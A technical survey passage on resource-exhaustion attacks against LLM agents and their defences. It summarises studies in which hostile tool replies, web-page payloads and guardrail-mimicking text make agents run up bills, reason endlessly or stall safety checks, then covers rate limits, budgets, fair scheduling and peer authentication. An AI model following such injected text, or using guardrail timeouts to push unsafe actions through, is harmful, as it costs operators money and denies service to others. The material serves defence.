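total input = N·P + N(N − 1)/2·T

For P = 1,000, T = 2,000 and N = 10, the total is 10,000 + 45 × 2,000 = 100,000 tokens. The nine results that re-enter the history contain only 18,000 tokens, but the model processes each of them five times on average. The first result adds the most tokens to the total because all nine later calls include it, so an attacker who can pad only one result would pad the first.

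Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, observed this in a small test with GPT-5.5. They gave an agent a three-page document search and added 400 tokens of padding to the first result. Each of the three later calls grew by just over 400 tokens, although the later results had no padding. When they padded every result, the excess rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed its task every time, so its operator would have seen nothing wrong in the output.

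The main measurements cover 243 sessions on six model families. The attacker controls the replies of a tool that the operator has already approved, but not the user's task or the agent's settings. In most of the attacks, the replies combine padding with a reason to request more, such as a note that further matches are on the next page. In one variant the attacker keeps the first replies small to avoid suspicion, and in another the attacker asks the model for lengthy analysis because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

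In the most extreme session, on Mistral-Large, the total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio overstates the damage because ordinary sessions also use many times the input of their first call. Their median ratio was 24 on Mistral-Large and between 35 and 55 on four of the other five model families. A short first prompt also inflates the ratio. In the ten-call example above, the ratio is 100. If the starting prompt shrinks from 1,000 tokens to 100, the total input falls from 100,000 tokens to 91,000, but the ratio rises to 910.

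At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive ordinary session. However, there were only nine ordinary sessions, and they used a different task. The 69 attack sessions with known prices averaged 82 cents, so an operator who accepted a thousand of them a day would pay about $820 a day.

Most of the attacks' cost came from keeping the agent running for more turns. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacks and normal work that both took exactly four turns, the attacks cost only 0.88 to 1.31 times as much. This fits the formula, by which the model rereads 6 results over 4 calls but 780 over 40. On Llama-3.3-70B, the bluntest attack did poorly because the agent stopped within two turns, while the variant that started gently kept it running much longer. In a separate experiment, keeping old results in full raised the average cost by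 21% to 36% compared with shortening or deleting them. That saving is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace a limit on the number of calls.

A peer is in the same position as this attacker whenever its text enters the task history after the work has begun. In an open network this can happen in several ways:

- The node delegates part of its task to the peer, and the peer's answer comes back like a tool result.
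- The peer's request contains a link, and the node has to read page after page from a server that the peer runs.
- The node asks for missing details, and the peer answers each question at great length.
- The peer continues an earlier conversation, which the node reloads in full.

A peer that sends one message to a node with only trusted tools has less control. It can still pad the message, which is part of P, so the model processes it N times. A 30,000-token message followed by ten calls adds 300,000 tokens of input. Unlike the attacker in the study, the peer also writes the task, so it can ask for something that takes many steps.

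Caching reduces these sums, including for operators who rent their model, since many providers charge less for input they have recently processed. The saving disappears if the history changes near the beginning, because the server must then reprocess everything after the change.

### Stretching a chain of tool calls

A tool can make an agent write more as well as read more. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified tool servers to withhold the real result until the agent had made a series of calls in the right order, each with a very long argument. The tool's name and function stayed the same, and its last reply contained the correct result. They then used an automated search to adjust the wording of the tool's descriptions and messages until agents reliably complied.

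A single answer was limited to 16,384 tokens, but a chain of six calls can reach that limit six times. Across six models and two sets of test queries, the agents wrote between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query. The largest increase was on Mistral-Large, which wrote 87 tokens with the unmodified tools and 57,255 with the modified ones, 658 times as many. The attack worked and the final answer was still correct in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the queries.

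The team also measured the effect on other users of the machine, a node with eight H200 accelerators handling 25 queries at once. Under attack, key-value caches filled 35% to 74% of the space set aside for them, up from typically less than 1%. Other requests ran at about half their usual speed. Energy use rose to between 100 and 560 times that of normal queries.

Models that checked the transcripts for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of these attacks, because the transcripts contained none. Limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the resources each attack used, but the attacks usually still succeeded within those limits. Operators should therefore assume that a hostile party can use the full budget on every task.

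The study tested agents in a simulator with predefined tool results, on queries that needed one tool. Agents with many tools might abandon a troublesome one and try another, or they might get stuck in more ways. The attacker must also control a tool server, which an ordinary peer does not, so the study is most relevant to nodes that call tools or agents run by strangers.

### Drawing out the reasoning

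*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that slowed agents down by making them reason more. A short string, the trigger, leads the agent to open a web page. The payload on that page poses a long reasoning problem and encourages the agent to keep reasoning at length in later steps. Because the agent rereads its history before each step, one visit can slow down the rest of the task.

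On a simulated shopping task with Llama 3.1 70B, the attack increased the agent's running time from 30 seconds to 325 and its reasoning tokens by a factor of 9.7. Accuracy stayed at about 95%. An email agent and an agent that operates a computer slowed down by similar amounts. A node with a five-minute timeout would have failed most of these tasks, although the agent was on course to finish them correctly.

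The attack's weak point was the trigger, which led the agent to the page in 89% to 95% of trials with full access to the model, but in only 39% to 58% with access through a public interface. Once the agent reached the page, the payload didn't always take effect. Multiplying the success rates of the trigger and the payload, as the paper suggests, gives about 48% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the shopping task. Finding the trigger for that setting took 4,310 calls and cost about $10, compared with a few cents for ThinkTrap, and the payload needed another 900 trial runs. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring an irrelevant puzzle.

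In an open agent network, an attacker may be able to skip the difficult part of the attack, the trigger, because A2A lets a peer attach a link to its request and a node may be set up to open such links. The payload is hard to filter because it can look relevant to the task. Li, Mu and colleagues point out that a tight limit on reasoning cuts off honest peers with difficult problems, while a loose one still allows a slower version of the attack.

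### When the safety check becomes the bottleneck

Many operators place a second language model, called a guardrail, between the agent and its tools. It reads the conversation and the proposed action, writes a short analysis, and allows or blocks the action. The agent has to wait for this decision before each action, so slowing the guardrail slows the whole node.

Earlier overload attacks barely affected guardrails. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried six of them in *From Shield to Target* and got at most 1.2 times the normal number of tokens, because a guardrail inspects an embedded puzzle without trying to solve it. They then wrote text that resembled the guardrail's own form of analysis, which made it analyse far more than the decision required and produce 13 to 63 times the normal number of tokens. The texts were developed on a single open model with 8 billion parameters and worked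 unchanged on eight others, including models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The texts imitate an analytical format that guardrails from different makers largely share, whereas ThinkTrap's prompts depended on quirks of individual models.

In working agent systems, the peak increase in latency ranged from 18-fold for a desktop agent to 148-fold for a group of agents built with LangGraph. The LangGraph agents shared one guardrail, so a single poisoned document delayed agents that had never read it. The slowdown at a particular node depends on how many checks its guardrail can run at once.

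When a guardrail check reaches its time or token limit, the node must either allow the action, which lets an attacker use the delay to get an unsafe action through, or block it, which lets an attacker stop legitimate work. Blocking is the better choice when the text that caused the delay came from the peer that requested the task, because that peer loses only its own task. If the text came from a public page, blocking makes an honest peer lose its task. Separate queues for different peers keep the delay from spreading, and a node should count the guardrail's tokens towards the budget of the task that caused them.

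A more capable guardrail does not solve this. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that stronger models could reason for longer because they followed the injected structure more faithfully. Simple checks in ordinary code, such as a list of permitted tools or a maximum payment, take the same time whatever the text contains. An operator can run these first and use the guardrail only for actions that remain in doubt.

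### Reading the published factors side by side

The largest reported figures for attacks on models and agents measure quite different things.

| Study | Largest factor | What increased | Baseline | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State* | 14,293 | Input tokens in a session | First call of the same session | A tool's replies |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 658 | Output tokens per query | Same model with normal tools | A tool server |
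| *Crabs* | Over 250 | Response latency | Latency without the attack | The prompt |
| *From Shield to Target* | 148 | Latency of an agent system | Normal operation | Text that the agent reads |
| *ThinkTrap* | 100 | Response latency | Normal operation | The prompt |
| *OTora* | About 10 | Reasoning tokens | Same agent without the attack | A trigger and a web page |

The order of the rows does not show which attack an operator should fear most. *OTora* has the smallest factor, yet a tenfold delay is enough to break a service that must answer within a minute. Factors can mislead even within one study. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the model Seed-32B had the smallest factor, about 65, because its normal answers were longer, but under attack it wrote 85,037 tokens per query, more than the 57,255 behind the record factor of 658. Operators can avoid this problem by recording the tokens, seconds and money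 each task uses and comparing suspicious tasks with their own normal traffic.

### Filling memory and disk

The agent program around the model can run out of resources too. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues built a tool called AgentDoS. It looks for places where an agent stores data, and it then writes ordinary-language requests to fill them. They tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them. Fifteen of the flaws have entries in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities.

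The attacker in this study is close to the anonymous peer. It can send requests to a web service and needs no control over tools, model or host. How it proceeds depends on how long the agent keeps the data:

- Some data disappears when the agent has answered. The attacker has to exhaust memory with one request, for instance by having the agent load the same huge page many times.
- Some data lasts until the conversation ends. One agent kept every database result in memory without sending it back to the model, so the model's input limit never stopped the growth.
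- Some data stays until somebody deletes it, and the attacker can add to it over any number of conversations.

One vulnerable agent could run out of disk space despite reasonable limits on its use. It allowed about ten turns per conversation and stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited each file to roughly 300 megabytes. But it never deleted the files, and anyone could start a new conversation. On a server with 10 gigabytes of free disk space, 34 such downloads are enough to fill the disk. The requests don't have to look suspicious, since downloading a file to summarize it is a normal task.

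AgentDoS combines source code analysis with live tests. It first lists the operations that store data and works out when the program releases that data. A language model then writes a request intended to reach one of those operations, and the tool rewrites the request based on how much memory or disk space it used. A flaw counts only if the agent stops responding. All 36 reported flaws met that standard, and a manual check of 103 places the tool had marked safe found two more.

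Each agent ran on only its minimum recommended hardware, or on 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 of disk if its developers gave no figure, while the attack files were as large as 30 gigabytes. A server with more disk space would last longer, but it would still fail eventually if nothing deleted the data. The tool also needs the source code, so the study gives no failure rate for closed commercial agents.

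Luo and colleagues argue that overloading the model itself is unlikely to affect an agent's other users, because most agents rent their models from providers that isolate customers from each other. This is plausible for the model's availability, but all the peers of one node share its operator's account, so the provider's isolation doesn't protect them from each other. A hostile peer can use up the shared quota or run up the operator's bill, as in the denial-of-wallet sessions.

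Memory and disk exhaustion are comparatively simple to fix. After the researchers reported a download flaw in AutoGPT, its developers limited each file to 100 megabytes and each task's directory to 1 gigabyte, and had the program delete the directory when the task ends. An operator still has to limit the number of simultaneous tasks, since ten full directories would fill a 10-gigabyte disk.

Storage records should also show how much each peer has used. An attacker can fill a disk almost to its limit and leave, so that the next honest request causes a crash. If the log recorded only the failed request, the operator would block the wrong peer.

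## Rate limits, spending caps and fair scheduling

Quotas on memory and disk protect a node's storage. To protect its other resources, the operator has to limit how much work one peer may request and how much a single task may cost, and decide whose request runs next when the model is busy.

### The token bucket

A common way to limit a rate is the token bucket. The word "token" here means a permit to do something once, not a piece of text, and "permit" is the clearer term. The node keeps a bucket of permits for each peer, with two settings. The refill rate r is the number of permits that the bucket gains per unit of time, and the burst size b is the most it can hold. When a request arrives, the node does the following:

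1. It takes the number of permits left after the peer's last request and adds r times the time since then, up to a maximum of b.
2. If the result is at least one, it removes a permit and accepts the request.
3. Otherwise it refuses the request, preferably with a note of when the next permit is due.

The node only has to store the number of permits and the time of the last update. Over any period T, it accepts at most b + r × T requests from that peer.

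Suppose the refill rate r is 10 permits a minute and the burst size b is 20. A peer that has been quiet for a while sends 30 requests at once. The node accepts 20 and refuses 10. Six seconds later the peer has one new permit, and from then on it gets 10 a minute, however many requests it sends. That allows at most 30 requests in the first minute and 620 in the first hour. The burst allowance is for honest peers, which may split a job into 15 requests and send them together. A hostile peer gets the same allowance, so b should be no larger than the node can handle at once.

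A simpler limiter counts requests in each calendar minute and resets to zero when the next minute begins. With a limit of ten, a peer can send ten requests in the last second of one minute and ten more in the first second of the next. The token bucket also allows bursts, but the operator sets their maximum size.

A request can use more than one permit. If each permit stands for a thousand model tokens or one cent, the same bucket limits computation or spending instead of the number of messages.

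### Which flood each limit misses

| Limit | What it protects | A flood that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | The work of accepting and reading messages | A few prompts that each draw out a very long answer |
| Simultaneous tasks | Task slots | Short tasks in quick succession; with five slots and two-second tasks, a peer can run 150 a minute |
| Model tokens per hour | Model time | Half-open tasks, idle streams and large downloads, which use few tokens while they hold other resources |
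| Money per day | The bill | Work on hardware that the operator already owns, and short bursts that stay within the day's budget |

An operator needs all four, since an attacker can target whichever resource has no limit. Limits on simultaneous tasks and on model tokens work particularly well together because they protect largely different resources.

A spending cap for the whole node can turn a denial-of-wallet attack into a denial of service. If the operator allows $50 a day and an attacker spends it by nine in the morning, the node is closed to everyone until midnight. The cap is still worth having, because a day offline is usually better than an unlimited bill, but each peer also needs a smaller cap of its own.

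### Charging for work whose cost is unknown

A limit on tokens or money is hard to enforce because nobody knows, when a task arrives, how much it will use. If the node charges only at the end, a peer can start fifty expensive tasks before the first charge appears. The usual solution is to reserve the most that each model call could cost before making it, as a hotel places a hold on a credit card. After the call, the node measures the actual use, releases the unused part of the reservation, and stops the task if the next reservation doesn't fit the budget.

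For example, a task might have a budget of 10 cents on a model that costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The first call has 4,000 tokens of input and may write up to 2,000, so the node reserves 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 cents. The model writes only 400 tokens, so the call costs 1.8 cents and the node refunds 2.4. If the input grows by 1,500 tokens per call and the model keeps writing 400, the next two calls cost 2.25 and 2.7 cents, which leaves 3.25. The fourth call would need a reservation of 5.55 cents. The node can either refuse it or lower the output limit to 466 tokens, which the remaining money covers, and tell the agent to finish with what it has. With the lower limit, the peer gets a partial answer instead of an error.

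Deciding how much to reserve for each call is difficult in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents an agent budget library that reserves four to six times the actual cost by default. An estimate that adapts to earlier calls reserved a median of about twice the actual cost. Counting the input with the provider's own tokenizer was almost exact but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Since the node refunds the difference, the main drawback of a high estimate is that it limits how many calls a peer can run at once on the same budget.

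A reservation can also be too low. Khan warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover. For those models, the provider's own setting for reasoning effort has to be the main limit. An operator who runs the model can count every token and stop the generation. When a peer cancels a call, the provider's final usage report may be missing. If the node refunded the whole reservation at every cancellation, a peer could start expensive answers and cancel them just before the end. It is safer to keep the reservation until the real figure is available.

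Budgets can also fail when several agents spend from one account. If a task has $1 left and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, each sees enough for an 80-cent call, and together they spend $1.60. In Khan's test, agents overspent an unprotected budget in all 30 runs. With a lock, which makes checking and subtracting one indivisible step, they overspent in none. Code that makes this mistake won't compile with Khan's library, but the order of operations matters more than the tool. In a single-agent test, a four-line counter with the same estimate held the limit just as well.

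Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns from 21 open-source projects. The most expensive overrun cost one user about $2,150. The reports show that ordinary software faults, such as endless retries, can run up large bills without an attacker. Khan selected projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are.

Every task needs a deadline as well as a budget, because an agent that waits on a slow website may spend nothing while it holds its slot and perhaps a connection. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines limits on several resources with a time limit, and requires the budgets that an agent hands to its helpers to stay, together, within its own. If a node has $1 for a task and gives two helpers 40 cents each, it can spend only 20 cents itself. In the paper's experiments, no delegated budget broke this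 rule, and the contracts cut token use by 90% in workflows that repeat a step many times.

### Four safeguards inside a task

An agent can also watch for warning signs before the money runs out. In the denial-of-wallet study, where a tool's padded replies kept adding to the bill, Zhang and colleagues tested four safeguards at three levels of strictness. The safeguards run before each new call to the model.

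| Safeguard | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size, per session and per turn | 20,000 and 8,000 tokens | 50,000 and 20,000 | 200,000 and 100,000 |
| Growth of the prompt in one turn | 5,000 tokens, or twice the first prompt | 10,000, or three times | 50,000, or ten times |
| Tool use: turns in a row, calls per turn, total calls | 3, 2 and 10 | 5, 3 and 15 | 10, 5 and 30 |
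| Spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The comparison with the first prompt applies only when the prompt has grown by more than 2,000 tokens, because a very short first prompt would otherwise cause constant false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks against each level, and the safeguards stopped all 41 each time. The growth check contributed most. Without it, the other safeguards stopped most types of attack two to four turns later, after the attack had used 4 to 15 times as much. Because recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, the team also constructed seven traces designed to stay under the moderate thresholds. One grew by 9,999 tokens per turn, just under the 10,000 limit. Other safeguards caught the traces that got past the growth check, and the largest loss was 10.5 cents. In 25 live attack sessions, the safeguards stopped 23, and a provider's own size limit stopped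 the other two.

The loss exceeded 10 cents because the spending safeguard adds up past costs and acts only after the total crosses the threshold. A call that starts when the total is 9.9 cents can take the task well over. Reserving the cost before each call would prevent this.

Even with these safeguards, a peer can use up the full allowance on one task and then submit another. A 10-cent cap would cut the bill for a thousand of the attack sessions from about $820 to roughly $100, but one peer could still run up that bill. The operator therefore also has to limit how many tasks a peer may start.

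Fixed limits interrupted long honest tasks. The moderate limit on tool use interrupted all 60 test workflows of 8 to 12 steps. A revised version that allowed long chains if the prompt grew slowly interrupted none, and combined with the other safeguards it still stopped every recorded attack. The spending cap then interrupted 7 of the 60. In another test, a fixed cap of 10 cents let 13 of 24 tasks finish, and nine of the 11 failures came after the agent had completed nine of its ten steps. A cap that rose to 16 cents as the agent passed verified milestones let 22 finish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may come from the larger budget alone. Releasing money in stages is still attractive for unknown peers, provided the node's own code verifies the progress instead of relying on the model or a tool to report it.

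Shortening a task's history disrupts it less than stopping it. Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of shortening it on tasks that needed information from earlier steps. When they deleted old tool results, only 2 of 12 tasks succeeded on each of two providers. When ordinary code replaced each old result with a short summary of its facts, 10 of 12 succeeded on one provider and 11 on the other, about as many as with the full history. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but the gap between summarising and deleting is too large to put down to chance. Summarising may work less well on long free-form documents, because facts are harder to extract from them than from structured records.

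Few developers seem to build in such protection. Zhang and colleagues took a random sample of public code repositories for MCP servers and connections, and read the full code of the 95 that were still available. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, even counting ordinary rate limiters. One limited cost, and none had all four. These repositories contain tool servers rather than A2A nodes, and an operator may set limits in a gateway that the code doesn't show. The maintainers of MCP's Python development kit also told the team that controlling what returns to the model is the job of the host application, the program that runs the agent. That division is fair, but *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed existing MCP defences and found that most protect tools, while the host has comparatively little protection.

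### Serving whoever has had least

Caps limit how much a peer can use, but they waste capacity when the node is quiet. In *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured this with a ten-minute load from 27 clients, built from the records of a public chatbot site. A limit of 5 requests a minute per client kept response times low, but the server processed only 340 tokens a second, less than half its capacity. A limit of 30 raised this to 747 tokens a second, but the busiest clients again delayed everyone else.

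Their alternative, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), refuses nobody and only decides whose request goes next. It keeps a counter of the service each client has received, with one point for every input token and two for every output token, which takes more work. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A request arrives and joins the queue. If its client had nothing waiting, the scheduler raises that client's counter to the lowest among the clients already in the queue, unless it is higher anyway. If the queue is empty, the scheduler uses the counter of the last client to leave it.
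2. When the running batch has room, the scheduler picks the client with the lowest counter and takes its oldest request. It adds the input tokens to the counter at once, and repeats this until the next request doesn't fit in memory.
3. After every pass through the model, each client's counter rises by two points for every token the model has written for it.
4. Finished requests leave the batch, and the scheduler fills the space in the same way.

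Suppose each request from client A has 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and each request from client B has 100 of both. Each of A's requests adds 3,000 points to A's counter, and each of B's adds 300 to B's. If both always have requests waiting, the scheduler serves about ten of B's requests for each of A's, however many A sends. It doesn't have to predict the length of an answer, because the counter rises while the model writes.

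Raising the counter in step 1 prevents clients from saving up credit while idle. Without this step, a client that had been idle for an hour would return with a very low counter and monopolise the server until it caught up. Every newly created identity on an open network would do the same, since new counters start at zero. Sheng and colleagues tested a version without this step and found that it favoured a client that had earlier been partly idle.

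The method comes with a guarantee. Let M be the number of tokens that fit in the running batch, and L the longest permitted input. The counters of any two waiting clients never differ by more than

U = max(L, 2M)

because the scheduler always picks the lowest counter, and after that a client can gain at most one batch's worth of output before the others get their turn. While a client has requests waiting, the service it receives equals the rise in its counter. Two clients' counters differ by at most U at the start of a period and at most U at the end, so the service they receive in between differs by at most 2U. This holds for a minute or a month. Sheng and colleagues also proved that no scheduler can guarantee a gap smaller than 2M if it keeps the server full and never interrupts a request, so VTC is within a factor of two of the best possible.

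The guarantee is weaker on large servers. The paper's test server had room for 10,000 tokens, so the gap could reach 40,000 points, or 20,000 output tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has room for about 549,000 tokens. Its gap could reach 1.1 million output tokens, which would take the entire server about four and a half minutes to generate at 4,000 tokens a second. An operator can narrow the gap by limiting how much of the batch one client may occupy. This leaves some memory idle, but that seems worthwhile for a node that serves strangers.

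On the 27-client load, VTC roughly halved the largest gap in service compared with first come, first served, without slowing the server. In another test, one client sent a steady 30 requests a minute while a second kept increasing its rate until it exceeded its share. The first client's response time barely changed.

To use VTC safely, the agent has to pass the peer's identity to the model server with every call, or the server will treat the whole node as a single client. The operator also still needs a spending cap, because VTC fills idle capacity with whatever work is waiting. That is sensible on hardware the operator owns but expensive on a model billed by the token. Clients can have different weights, so an operator could give known partners four times the share of an unknown peer.

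### Refinements for caches and agents

VTC ignores the computation saved when requests begin with the same text and can share a cache. Schedulers that favour such requests are faster, but a client can then monopolise the server by sending many requests with the same long opening. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which each client gets an allowance, and the scheduler prefers requests that match the cache only among clients with some allowance left. When all the waiting clients have used up their allowances, they get new ones. This scheduler processed up to 2.87 times as much as VTC, but its fairness guarantee is slightly looser.

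Token counts are also a rough measure of server load. *Equinox* (2025) points out that equal numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of resources, and it keeps separate counters for the user's experience and the operator's resources. *Justitia* (2025) measures load as cache memory held over time, which better reflects the burden of long answers. It ranks whole agents by when they would finish if they all shared the server equally. This requires estimating each agent's total memory use over time when it arrives, so a peer that can make a heavy task look light may get an early place.

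*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures each agent's slowdown instead of relying on such predictions. Slowdown is the agent's time on the shared server, including waiting, divided by the time it would need alone. An agent that needs 120 seconds alone and takes 420 has a slowdown of 3.5, as does a single request that needs 4 seconds and takes 14. The system corrects for how busy the server is and gives priority to the agents furthest behind their fair share. The slowdown of the worst-affected 1% fell by 44% on average, while the server kept at least 92% of the throughput of the best existing system.

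These tests used ordinary workloads. Lee and colleagues divide capacity equally among active tasks, so on an open node a peer with fifty tasks would be entitled to fifty shares. To prevent this, the operator would have to divide capacity among peers first, then among each peer's tasks.

### Taking turns under attack

Li, Wang and colleagues attacked a 70-billion-parameter model in the *ThinkTrap* study. A scheduler that made long answers take turns kept the service available, but a filter against repetitive answers failed. The filter looked for four-token sequences that recurred too often, and it missed many of the long answers because they repeated ideas more than exact wording. Checking every answer also slowed the server from the start. A second model could look for repeated ideas, but the team thought this would take too much computation to run on live traffic.

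The scheduler gave each request a turn of 1,024 tokens. The server then paused the request, saved its state and put it at the back of the queue. Legitimate requests for long answers also took longer, because the server kept interrupting them. Suppose the server can run 16 requests at once and 80 are active. Each request then runs a fifth of the time, so an answer of 8,192 tokens, which needs eight turns, takes about five times as long as usual. An answer of 500 tokens finishes in its first turn.

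Li, Wang and colleagues expect this defence to fail when many clients attack at once, because long requests fill the queue and everyone waits longer for a turn. Their published measurements cover only a single attacker. Paused requests also take up space, about a terabyte on a model of this size for a hundred answers that have each reached 32,768 tokens. A node using this defence should therefore limit how many paused requests each peer may have.

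The team describes this scheduler as a form of VTC, but the two differ. VTC as Sheng and colleagues published it never interrupts a running answer, so attack prompts that fill a batch hold its memory until they finish. However, it counts service per client, whereas giving every request equal turns lets a peer get more service by sending more requests. Ideally, a node would keep a counter for each peer and pause any request whose peer has received far more service than the others. Sheng and colleagues suggest such pauses as future work.

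### Limits across several servers

A busy node may run as several copies behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. If each of four copies allows a peer ten requests a minute, the peer can get forty. The operator can deal with this in several ways:

- Divide the limit, so that each copy allows 2.5 requests a minute. This needs no coordination, but it turns away an honest peer whose requests happen to reach the same copy.
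- Send each peer to the same copy every time. The limit is then exact, although a heavy peer can overload its copy while the others are idle.
- Keep the count in one shared database. Every request then needs an extra lookup, and the check and the subtraction must be one step, as with sub-agents that share a budget.
- Lend permits in batches. Each copy borrows, say, ten permits from the shared count and spends them without asking again. The total stays within the limit, but some permits may sit unused on one copy while another refuses requests.

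Khan's library works only within a single program, and Khan recommends a shared quota service for budgets that span several programs. The operator must also decide what happens if that service fails. Accepting every request would give attackers a reason to target the quota service, while refusing every request would turn its failure into an outage. A small fixed limit on each copy of the program is a reasonable fallback.

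Fair scheduling also gets harder with several copies of a model. One central scheduler could keep all the counters, but when Cao and colleagues tested a central version of their method with eight copies, coordination added around 40% to the time for generating text. They therefore let each copy schedule its own queue, while a light central component spreads each client's work across the copies. This loosens the fairness guarantee, because the permitted gap between two clients grows in proportion to the number of copies.

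### When one peer can pose as many

Per-peer limits work only if the node can tell peers apart, which a Sybil attacker prevents by using many false identities. Each identity gets its own rate, burst and budget, so with the token bucket from the earlier example, a hundred of them can send 2,000 requests at once.

Fair scheduling has the same weakness, even though it has no fixed limit to evade. If one honest peer competes with 99 false ones, VTC gives it a hundredth of the server, as designed. The guaranteed maximum wait also grows with the number of identities, regardless of how many requests the others send. Sheng and colleagues proved that a client with nothing queued or running waits at most 2(n − 1)U/a for its next request to start, where n is the number of clients and a is the lowest rate at which the server works, in points per second. For their test server, with U = 20,000 and an assumed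 rate of 1,000 points a second, the longest possible wait is six minutes with ten clients and eleven hours with a thousand.

A single cap on all unknown peers combined, like the one for half-open tasks, still protects known partners and the operator's budget, but honest unknown peers have to share whatever part of it the attacker leaves unused.

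## Authenticating unknown peers and the problem of false identities

Authentication lets a node recognise a peer when it comes back, as per-peer limits require, but operators can easily expect too much of it. An operator deciding whether to serve a stranger wants to know three different things:

- Does the caller hold the key that it claims to hold?
- Which person or organisation is behind it?
- Will it behave?

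Authentication shows whether the caller holds the key. It identifies the person or organisation behind the caller only if someone trustworthy has checked who owns that key. It does not predict how the caller will behave, since hostile members and compromised peers can authenticate too.

Recognizing a peer is still useful because it lets a node count that peer's requests, show it only its own tasks, and block it for as long as it keeps the same identity.

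### What a stranger can prove

An API key is a long secret string that a node issues to a peer, which then sends it with every request. OAuth adds a separate server that checks the peer and issues credentials, which can expire quickly and allow only certain actions. Anyone who has a copy of an API key or OAuth credential can usually use it. An unknown peer must register before it can prove anything with either method. If registration asks only for an email address, the key shows only that the caller registered that address or got the key from someone who did.

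In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too and proves during the handshake that it holds the matching private key. That key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper can't copy it. The documentation of Certified, a tool for mutual TLS, describes a server that compares the client's certificate with a store of known clients before it reads any HTTP. This check keeps strangers from reaching the agent, which defeats the purpose of an open node. The node could instead accept certificates from outside authorities, and a stranger could then prove whatever the authority had checked about it.

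A signed agent card lets the peer that reads it check that nothing has changed. The signer puts the card into a standard form and signs the result, and the reader puts the card into the same form and checks the signature. The documentation of AG2, an agent framework, notes that the signature still holds after the card has passed through a cache or a registry, whereas TLS protects only a connection. The reader must still know which key to trust. In the Agentic AI Foundation's description of the scheme, the signature can include the address of the key set needed to check it. An attacker can therefore alter a card, sign it with a new key and give the address of a key set that contains that key, and the signature will be mathematically valid. Readers need a list of signers they accept, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* stresses, and a rule for what to do when a signer revokes a key.

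ANP builds on decentralised identifiers, each of which leads to a document containing the peer's public keys. ANP's method places this document on a web domain, so an unknown peer can prove that it holds a key published there. Other methods derive the identifier from the key, so anyone can create thousands of identities by generating thousands of keys. Decentralised identifiers also remove the central account provider, which might have checked who was opening accounts.

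How well an authentication method is implemented matters at least as much as which method is chosen. The CORAL protocol anchors identity in decentralised identifiers and blockchain wallets, yet its stream gateway is faulty. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* also traced integrity flaws in the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), a competitor of A2A, to its optional message signatures.

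| Method | What a peer with no prior relationship can prove | Main weakness on an open node |
|---|---|---|
| API key or OAuth | Nothing until it registers, then that it holds the account's credential | A copied credential works for anyone |
| Mutual TLS | That it holds the key for a certificate, plus whatever the issuer checked | A store of known clients excludes strangers |
| Signed agent card | Nothing about a request that it sends | It identifies the agent that others call |
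| Signed HTTP request | That it holds a key published at a particular web address | New addresses are cheap |
| Decentralised identifier | That it holds the identifier's key, and with ANP's method a link to a domain | Some kinds of identifier are free |

### Signing each request

Signed HTTP requests suit an open network well because the peer needs no account with the node. The technique comes from RFC 9421, a published internet standard for signing parts of an HTTP message. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, apply it to bots and agents as follows:

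1. The peer's operator publishes one or more public keys at an HTTPS address.
2. The peer signs selected parts of each request with a matching private key. It adds the signature, an expiry time and the address of the keys to the request's headers.
3. The node fetches the keys from that address, unless it already has them, and checks the signature.

The address then serves as the peer's name and stays the same when the operator changes keys. A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who runs the agent or whether the agent is benign, and that an agent can freely abandon one address for another. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

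The minimum signature is too weak for A2A because it has to cover only the node's host name and the peer's key address, not the method, path or body of the request. Anyone who obtains one such request can attach its signature to different contents and send them to the same host until the signature expires, which may take a day. Meunier and Major made signing the body optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages. But an A2A task usually travels in the body, so a compromised proxy could keep the signature and replace a hotel search with a request for a fifty-page report. A node should require a signature that covers the method, the path and a hash of the body. To stop exact copies as well, it must check that each request carries a one-time number it hasn't seen before and record that number in the same step, as with shared budgets.

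Meunier and Major require the node to look up stored keys by address and key together. If it looked them up by key alone, an attacker could publish a key at its own address, let the node fetch it, and then sign a request that names a victim's address. The node would find the key in its store, accept the signature and attribute the request to the victim.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with because the protocol has no revocation. The operator can remove a stolen key from the published set, but a node may still accept the key until its cached copy of the set expires, which takes up to a day with the cache lifetime in the draft's example.

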